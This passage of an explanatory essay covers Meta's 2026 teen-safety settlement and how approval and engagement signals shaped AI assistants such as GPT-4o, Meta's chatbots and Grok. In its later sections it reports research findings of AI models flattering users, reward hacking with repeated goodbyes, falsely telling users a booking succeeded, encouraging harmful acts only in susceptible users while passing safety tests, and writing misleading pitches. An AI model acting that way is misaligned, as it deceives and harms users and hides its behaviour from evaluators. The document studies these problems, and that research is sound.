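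Advertisers pay for the feed, so in principle they could have demanded changes that users didn't. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies, including Unilever and Verizon, stopped advertising on Facebook in a boycott organized by civil rights groups over hate speech. Facebook's shares fell 8 percent on the day Unilever announced its decision. Zuckerberg told employees that "all these advertisers will be back on the platform soon enough". In the quarter that included the boycott, the company's revenue was 22 percent higher than a year earlier.

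The boycott had little effect on revenue because Facebook didn't depend on big brands. It had more than 9 million advertisers, and the 100 biggest spenders supplied only about 6 percent of its advertising revenue in 2019, according to the research firm Pathmatics. Facebook also sells ads by auction, so when a company like Unilever stops bidding, a smaller advertiser such as a local gym gets the slot for slightly less. The pandemic was pushing businesses to advertise online at the time, which may have hidden some of the boycott's effect, but any loss was too small to threaten the company. The boycott brought some concessions, including labels on rule-breaking posts that Facebook left up as newsworthy.

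### The courts

Users and advertisers had not corrected the harm, and American law was slow to do so. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress didn't pass broad rules on addictive design, and Daphne Keller explains in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars many of the laws state legislators have proposed. Lawyers eventually made progress by suing over features such as endless scrolling and notifications instead of over posts. Even so, the first large settlement came almost five years after the 2021 leak of Meta's research.

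In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. The trial judge upheld it in June, and it is now under appeal. Meta takes in that much about every 16 minutes, so the sum was trivial. But thousands of similar claims were pending, and a thousand verdicts of the same size would cost $6 billion.

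In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. They accused it of deliberately designing features to addict children and hiding this from the public. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had put profits ahead of safety. He told the court that Meta was "not going to make any money" from people who stepped away from its apps (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The trial ended after less than ten days, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify. Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. Some reports give a total of $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas.

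Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, with most of the terms lasting ten years.

| Feature | What changes for teenagers |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two-hour limit across both apps, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night use | Feeds blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | Most muted by default from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. |
| Like counts | Hidden by default |
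| Personalized ranking | Stays on unless the teenager or a parent turns it off |
| Autoplay | Stays on unless the teenager or a parent turns it off |
| Endless scrolling | No change |

The settlement limits how long teenagers can use the apps but does little about engagement-based ranking. In *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, Shahid (2026) argues that Meta should have had to turn off autoplay and the personalized feed by default, because people rarely change default settings. Instagram's head testified that the company had struggled to get teenagers to use its "Take a Break" feature, and Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use the controls platforms offer over ranking. The two-hour limit should have more effect than these optional features, because a teenager has to persuade a parent to remove it.

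An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and internal documents and can report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. But the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to a researcher quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Parents and outside scientists may therefore never see whether, for example, the changes improved teenagers' sleep.

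The most unusual terms concern Meta's competitors. The states will receive about 30 percent of the money, roughly $5 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and make matching payments. Meta would then tighten its daily limit to one hour. These terms address a real problem, since teenagers may just move to other platforms if only one company restricts them. They also give state officials a financial reason to impose costs on Meta's rivals, and Keller could find no precedent for such an arrangement.

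TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later. It will pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states also settle, but Keller considers its promised changes weak compared with Meta's. In late November, researchers were still saying that Meta's deal would be effective only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat joined (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*).

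### Was the penalty large enough to matter?

The full $17 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, and the company will pay it in annual installments over ten years. It recorded the settlement as a $9.89 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026, which cut its operating profit by 37 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Revenue still rose 26 percent, and daily users across its apps reached 3.64 billion. The shares rose as much as 7 percent after the results came out.

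Comparing the penalty with Meta's total revenue makes it look too small, though, because most of Meta's users are adults and live outside the United States. In a 2023 study, Raffoul, Ward and colleagues estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. The guaranteed part of the settlement, at least $12 billion, would be around two and a half years of that revenue. If Meta expected to pay that much again for the next feature that keeps teenagers scrolling, it would have a good reason not to build it. But Meta earned revenue from teenagers for many years before it paid anything, and the features the settlement left unchanged can keep earning money.

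A larger judgment followed in October, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy. Meta says it will win on appeal. Its shares traded 2 percent higher after the announcement (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the judgment doesn't punish Meta for the design of its feeds.

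Florida is still suing over harm to children, and so are many school districts and families, whose claims the August settlement did not resolve. European regulators may go further than the American states did. In 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook breaks EU law. If it confirms those findings, it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue.

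## How do usage and approval signals shape AI assistants?

A feed selects from existing posts, so feedback from users mostly changes which posts come first. An AI assistant writes its own responses, and its developer can use similar feedback to change how it writes them. Premise 4 of the argument from precedent is that developers do this. Most of the evidence comes from Meta, which has published some of its methods, and from OpenAI, which had to explain an update that went wrong.

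### How feedback enters training

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. *Post-training* is the later training that shapes how it responds to users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model starts by learning to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

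Each kind of score is a *reward signal*. OpenAI combines several, which measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, much like each predicted action in a feed's value function.

A model writes too many responses in training for people to rate them all, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict the ratings, just as platforms predict how users would answer surveys that most of them never see. The original ratings can come from paid annotators who follow guidelines or from users who choose to click a rating button.

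Users' behavior can influence an assistant at several points:

| Feedback | What it records | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A user's reaction to one response | Training and launch decisions |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two responses a user prefers | Training and launch decisions |
| A/B test | How people rate and use a new version | Launch decisions |
| Retention target | How many people come back | What staff work on, and launch decisions |

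### When a flattering answer wins

In an invented example, someone shows an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid response explains the flaw and scores 0.8 for quality, but only 0.5 for user approval. A flattering response mentions the flaw briefly and praises the plan, scoring 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. The developer calculates:

total reward = quality + *w* × user approval

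| Weight on approval (*w*) | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 |

The flattering response scores 0.2 lower on quality and 0.4 higher on approval, so it wins once *w* exceeds 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. At lower weights, the higher-quality response still wins. Approval can be useful in other comparisons. If two responses are equally accurate but users find one easier to follow, even a small weight on approval will favor the clearer one.

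The safe range for *w* depends on how well the quality score detects the problem. If the annotators who judge quality also enjoy praise and give the flattering response 0.75, it is only 0.05 behind and wins once *w* exceeds 0.125.

Changes that are harmless separately can also do damage together. Suppose the developer already rewards predicted side-by-side choices with a weight of 0.4 and adds predicted thumbs-up ratings with a weight of 0.2. If both signals score the candid response 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, the candid response stays ahead when either signal is used alone. When both are used, their combined weight is 0.6, and the flattering response scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

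### Choosing between finished models

A developer can also let approval shape a product without including it in the training reward. For example, it could build five versions of a model, train none of them on user feedback, give each to a small group of users and launch the one people come back to most.

Choosing among versions of a model shapes it less strongly than training does, because the developer can choose only from the versions it built. If none of them flatters people, the developer can't pick one that does. But the effect can accumulate if each chosen version becomes the starting point for the next round. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year.

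A developer could truthfully say that it doesn't train on usage even if it chooses which models to release based on usage. Removing thumbs-up ratings from training would leave that influence in place. But when a developer selects among finished models, staff can try a model themselves and refuse to launch it, regardless of its usage numbers.

### Meta's experiment with heart emojis

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta much like the invented example. The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards that gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted "Love" reactions (heart emojis that users can add to a response), which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

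Users leave a heart on only about one response in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. People who gave hearts to a larger share of responses on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week, and each 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying. This is only a correlation, but hearts gave the engineers something they could measure for a single response. Platforms rank posts by predicted clicks for the same reason.

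Meta then tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight received about 1,280 hearts per million prompts, up from about 1,000. Its tone was more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. The model that predicted hearts sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, which users rarely reward, and it was poor at telling true responses from false ones.

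The chatbot learned to say "bye" more often because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot less likely to prolong a conversation, so approval and engagement are different targets, even though companies often use one to predict the other.

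This experiment is better evidence about approval signals than any account of a product launch, because only one weight changed. The damage depended on that weight. At a weight of 0.1, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes and considered the loss of helpfulness acceptable. They proposed using predicted hearts, alongside checks on accuracy and safety, to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the hearts users gave.

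### How users' choices trained GPT-4o

OpenAI was relying on users' preferences well before its troubled update in April 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the full article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT collected this feedback by showing people two responses and asking which they preferred, millions of times a day. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

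Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous responses and vote for one. OpenAI made GPT-4o the default model in May 2024. The model increased the number of daily users, and one person who worked on it called the increase a "wow" bump.

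According to people who worked on the model, some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make it unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because the model was successful. Most of these details come from anonymous employees, but OpenAI has confirmed that its reward signals included what users like and that it tests new models by side-by-side choices.

People may prefer a model because it is better. GPT-4o was faster than OpenAI's later reasoning models, which take time to work through hard problems, and it suited everyday tasks like drafting an email. But users' preference for GPT-4o rose without much improvement in the abilities OpenAI tested, which is worrying because it suggests that some of the model's appeal came from its manner.

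### The April 2025 update

OpenAI did not originally judge its work by how many people used it, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track usage. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used their demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the company.

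That month, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. The update included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

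HH did worse in a "vibe check" by the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said HH "felt off" because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Despite its testers' impressions, OpenAI launched HH because users had responded well in A/B tests.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had found the model's behavior slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI had instructed models in its Model Spec not to be sycophantic and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

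OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. Sam Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

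The rollback removed the most obvious flattery and returned hundreds of millions of people to an update from late March, known as GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

### What caused the flattery

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The invented example shows how adding a second approval signal to an existing one can have this effect. Employees gave the Times a simpler explanation, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

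The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said were the update's hidden instructions, which included "try to match the user's vibe". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes OpenAI designer Aidan McLaughlin as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published separate tests of each, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from thumbs-up ratings. Meta's experiment makes it plausible that the ratings mattered, but it used a different model and a different signal.

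The evidence about the launch decision is much stronger, because both OpenAI and its employees say that good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts. Platforms make the same kind of decision when they judge a feed change by a short A/B test.

OpenAI said that it would block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, it also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Measuring over longer periods helped Facebook discover that clickbait drove people away, but it may do less to prevent flattery. HH had won on both immediate preference and daily return, and someone who comes to rely on a flattering assistant could stay satisfied for a long time.

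It is still unclear why people in the A/B test liked a version that the public mocked within hours. The loudest critics may not have been typical users. It's also possible that praise works on people only until they learn that ChatGPT has praised thousands of others just as highly.

### GPT-5 and the return of growth targets

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though these cases can't show how many of them would have become ill anyway. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. A team from Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media later found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting signs of mental illness.

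Platformer reported a large backlash against GPT-5's launch and the decision to cut off GPT-4o immediately. People complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. One user told him that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success".

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year, which means at least ten million more daily users on a base of hundreds of millions. The same month, Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would relax some restrictions. Customers can now choose a personality for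 ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without flattery, by making ChatGPT faster, more reliable or better at finding information. Fidji Simo, who led the company's product work, wanted such improvements. But the target makes it harder for staff to defend a change that users dislike, and in this case managers had linked slow growth to the safer model's behavior.

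By December, competition from Google had led Altman to declare a "code red". In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals" and gave topping the LM Arena rankings as an example of what the company should achieve. He also wanted more personalization, according to the Journal and Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI told the Journal that it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety systems.

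OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's attention to retention by telling the Times that it aimed for "healthy engagement" and that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". YouTube made a similar inference from watch time in 2012. The argument is more convincing for someone who comes back because ChatGPT fixed their code than for someone who can't stop watching videos, but a return rate doesn't distinguish between these kinds of users. Users were also more likely to come back to HH, and OpenAI itself concluded that launching HH was a mistake.

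OpenAI eventually retired its most loved model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite more protests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported OpenAI's figure that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The article estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may have been several times higher, since ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

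OpenAI said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 took account of feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Around the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. OpenAI could therefore lose its most attached users and still grow. Usage alone doesn't explain the whole sequence. The company replaced a popular model with a safer one, partly retreated when customers complained, and then tried to make the safer models warmer.

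### Meta, xAI and other developers

Meta also makes chatbots that play characters, such as an invented friend or a fictional hero, on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state in *CharacterFlywheel* that the goal was to increase engagement. They measured how regularly people used the chatbots (breadth) and how much each user used them (depth). Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the version before. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

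The main reward used to train Meta's chatbots came from paid annotators, who compared responses by how engaging they were. Meta's engineers found thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when compliments and thanks are common. Users also often left useful clarifying questions unrated and rewarded only the final answer. The engineers used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes only to help choose good responses as training examples.

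The chatbot's twelfth version shows why a company might limit this kind of training out of self-interest. A reward model rated that version's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, but depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9 percent. The chatbot was also using far more emojis. The engineers then decided to treat a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning sign. This rule helps prevent a loss of engagement when the reward model predicts engagement wrongly, but it wouldn't protect users from a chatbot that really was hard to stop using.

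People may want a fictional character to be engaging in a way they wouldn't want a source of medical advice to be, so Meta's goal isn't wrong in itself. But each A/B test lasted only seven days, which is too short to detect a delayed drop in use like the one clickbait caused at Facebook, or to find out whether someone who talks to a character every evening has begun to see less of their friends.

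*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that Musk had championed a metric called "user active seconds" at xAI, his AI company. The metric tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot Grok. It is a worse guide to usefulness than return rate, because someone who gets the right answer in twenty seconds and leaves counts for much less than someone who argues with Grok for an hour.

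The Post also obtained the instructions for Grok's companion characters. One character was to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", and another was to add a question or a story if the conversation stalled. Such instructions can make a chatbot pursue engagement even if it wasn't trained on users' behavior. xAI did not respond to the Post's questions, and the article doesn't establish whether the company used active seconds in training or only to judge its products.

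These investigations don't show how Google or Anthropic uses feedback from users. Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena in November 2025, but a model can win votes by being more useful, and its rank doesn't reveal what it was trained on. Still, public leaderboards give every developer a reason to care about strangers' quick judgments, even if it never collects thumbs-up ratings. Premise 4 is well supported for OpenAI and Meta, but the evidence for xAI concerns its goals and instructions more than its training.

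### What the companies haven't disclosed

OpenAI's account of the April update doesn't give the weights on its reward signals, the length of its A/B tests or the importance of return rates in the decision to launch. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company also hadn't published its benchmarks for deciding when a model is ready, or technical details of its fixes. Georgetown Law also listed who had authorized the update as an open question. The public knows about local user preference optimization only because employees talked to reporters.

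Meta has published more about its methods, but its account has gaps. Nie and colleagues give formulas for the breadth and depth of engagement without defining what counts as engagement, so a 19.4 percent gain in depth could mean more messages, more minutes or something else.

Publishing the weights would also reveal less for an assistant than for a feed. X's weights apply to familiar actions, such as a reply or a report, so outsiders can roughly infer what the formula favors. A weight of 0.3 on "user approval" means little without the reward model that predicts approval and the examples that trained it. Developers would reveal more by releasing the results of experiments like Meta's, which compare versions of the same model with different weights, and by reporting how often they had overruled their own testers to launch the version that users preferred.

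## What happens to models and users when approval is the target?

When Meta trained a chatbot to win heart emojis, the chatbot became slightly less helpful, but that mainly made it a worse product. For the argument from precedent, it matters whether training for approval also produces responses that hurt people, and whether people approve of them anyway. Researchers have trained models to win approval, sales or engagement and examined what the models learned. They have also had people use flattering chatbots for between a few minutes and a month and measured the effects.

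### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model to write more responses like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process with the new version.

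Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful tactics. In simulated therapy, it encouraged people to act on urges such as drug use, violence or theft. When a ticket-booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. It did not mention the dangers of harmful acts users were considering, and it agreed strongly with their political views, however extreme.

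The simulated users rewarded this behavior because the researchers had designed them to. Most real people would not give a thumbs-up to a therapist who told them to take drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training can lead a model to target such a small group because doing so increases its reward. Suppose 98 of every 100 users reward good advice and 2 reward harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-ups. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets 100, and the reward doesn't account for the harm to the other two. In the experiment, each conversation came with a description of the user, and the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible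 or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting still emerged when the descriptions didn't reveal this. Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its response.

The team's remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

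No real users took part, so the experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give ratings that reward harm. The manipulation would also have been hard to detect. After training in which 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same as before on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, probably because those tests lacked the cues that triggered the manipulation.

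### Competing for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, compared two versions of each message and said which one they preferred and why. The researchers trained the models to write more messages like the winners and to predict the audience's reasons. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

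The table compares each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were misleading. I converted the paper's percentages to counts.

| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the original | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 23 | 27 |
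| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 9 | 13 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 52 | 66 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 58 | 74 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 80 | 57 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 17 | 49 |

In five of the six cases, the trained model both won and misled more often. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

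The sales result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14 percent rise is also only about three extra deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged the untrained Llama's pitches three times, and the number it flagged ranged from 18 to 26, so a change of three could easily be noise. The rise in Qwen's false posts is much too large to be noise of this kind.

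The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, false claims in campaign statements no longer rose on average, and posts encouraging harmful behavior became slightly less common. Misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased. Competition for approval can therefore make a model less honest, but it doesn't always. Llama's posts, for example, became more accurate as they became more popular.

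In the paper's one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). Simulated customers had preferred its pitches about as often, so what the model learned from them also worked on people. But the participants never received the products. A customer who expects a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, and a company that trained on returns as well as sales would have a reason to avoid the lie. There are fewer chances to correct a false claim in an election, because a voter who believes it may never find out it was false.

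### Keeping real users talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) reports experiments on the Chai Research app, where people chat with characters such as friends, mentors and fictional heroes. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most engaging. The chatbot itself wasn't trained on engagement. One version of the reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and a third combined the two. New users kept the same version for thirty days, and the researchers compared them with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

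| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would normally have come back on day 30, about 13 would have come back with the combined version. Such a large gain from picking among four replies gives any companion chatbot company a strong incentive to optimize for engagement.

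Of the reward models that Irvine and colleagues tested, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Avoiding replies that users rejected retained about twice as many additional users as prolonging conversations did. Facebook and YouTube similarly found that removing disappointing content could increase usage in the long run. A company can therefore get people to come back without making it hard for them to leave. But the study measured only engagement, so we can't tell from its results whether the users who stayed were better off.

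### Where sycophancy enters training

If approval ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, a model's sycophancy should jump when its developer starts training on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) checked this in open models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. In one test, the models often sided with the user at the expense of a correct answer even before post-training.

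For OLMo 3, a recent open model, learning to imitate example responses raised the sycophancy rate by 8 percentage points, and training on preferences added only 2.2 points. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, which rewards answers that a computer can check. Preference training raised the rate by 7.2 points in Tülu 3, another open model, but most of that model's increase came earlier. Across several kinds of sycophancy, imitation generally contributed the most.

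An assistant can therefore be sycophantic even if its developer didn't train it on approval, and removing thumbs-up ratings would not make it candid. Approval could still influence it indirectly, because the example responses often come from existing models, which may have learned to flatter from people's ratings. The developers of these open models also lack anything close to the millions of user choices a day that ChatGPT has collected. The results suggest that ordinary preference training adds little sycophancy, but they don't cover the heavy use of live feedback that preceded OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o.

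People tend to prefer responses that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of preference comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. The analysis found that whether a response matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. How much a model learns to agree with users depends on how strongly its developer optimizes for these preferences and what else the training rewards.

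### How flattery affects judgment

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged all of the posters to be in the wrong, but the models, on average, told 51 percent of them that they were not.

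Another test doesn't depend on Reddit's verdicts, which are an imperfect standard. Earlier research cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* presented models with moral conflicts from each side. In 48 percent of cases, the models supported whichever side the user took. If two roommates each asked about the same fight, both could believe that an impartial adviser had agreed with them.

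Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, and read either a flattering or a critical response. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

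| Difference between flattery and candor, on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but a drop of half a point after one conversation could still mean that some people never apologize. The researchers measured participants' intentions right after the conversation, not whether they later apologized. The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

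Cheng's team compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so the difference they found may combine two effects: flattery making people more stubborn and criticism making them more willing to admit fault. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the first effect by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In their experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the difference that Cheng's team found may therefore be a benefit of candor rather than a harm of flattery, though people who want an outside opinion still lose that benefit when a chatbot flatters them.

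### Approval of harmful answers

Participants in both of Cheng's experiments rated the flattering responses about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer that chose between the two chatbots by user ratings or willingness to return would have released the flattering one, which left people less willing to apologize.

Each participant had seen only one kind of response, so they might have chosen differently after trying both. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by having 500 people each talk briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. These participants tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than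 the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

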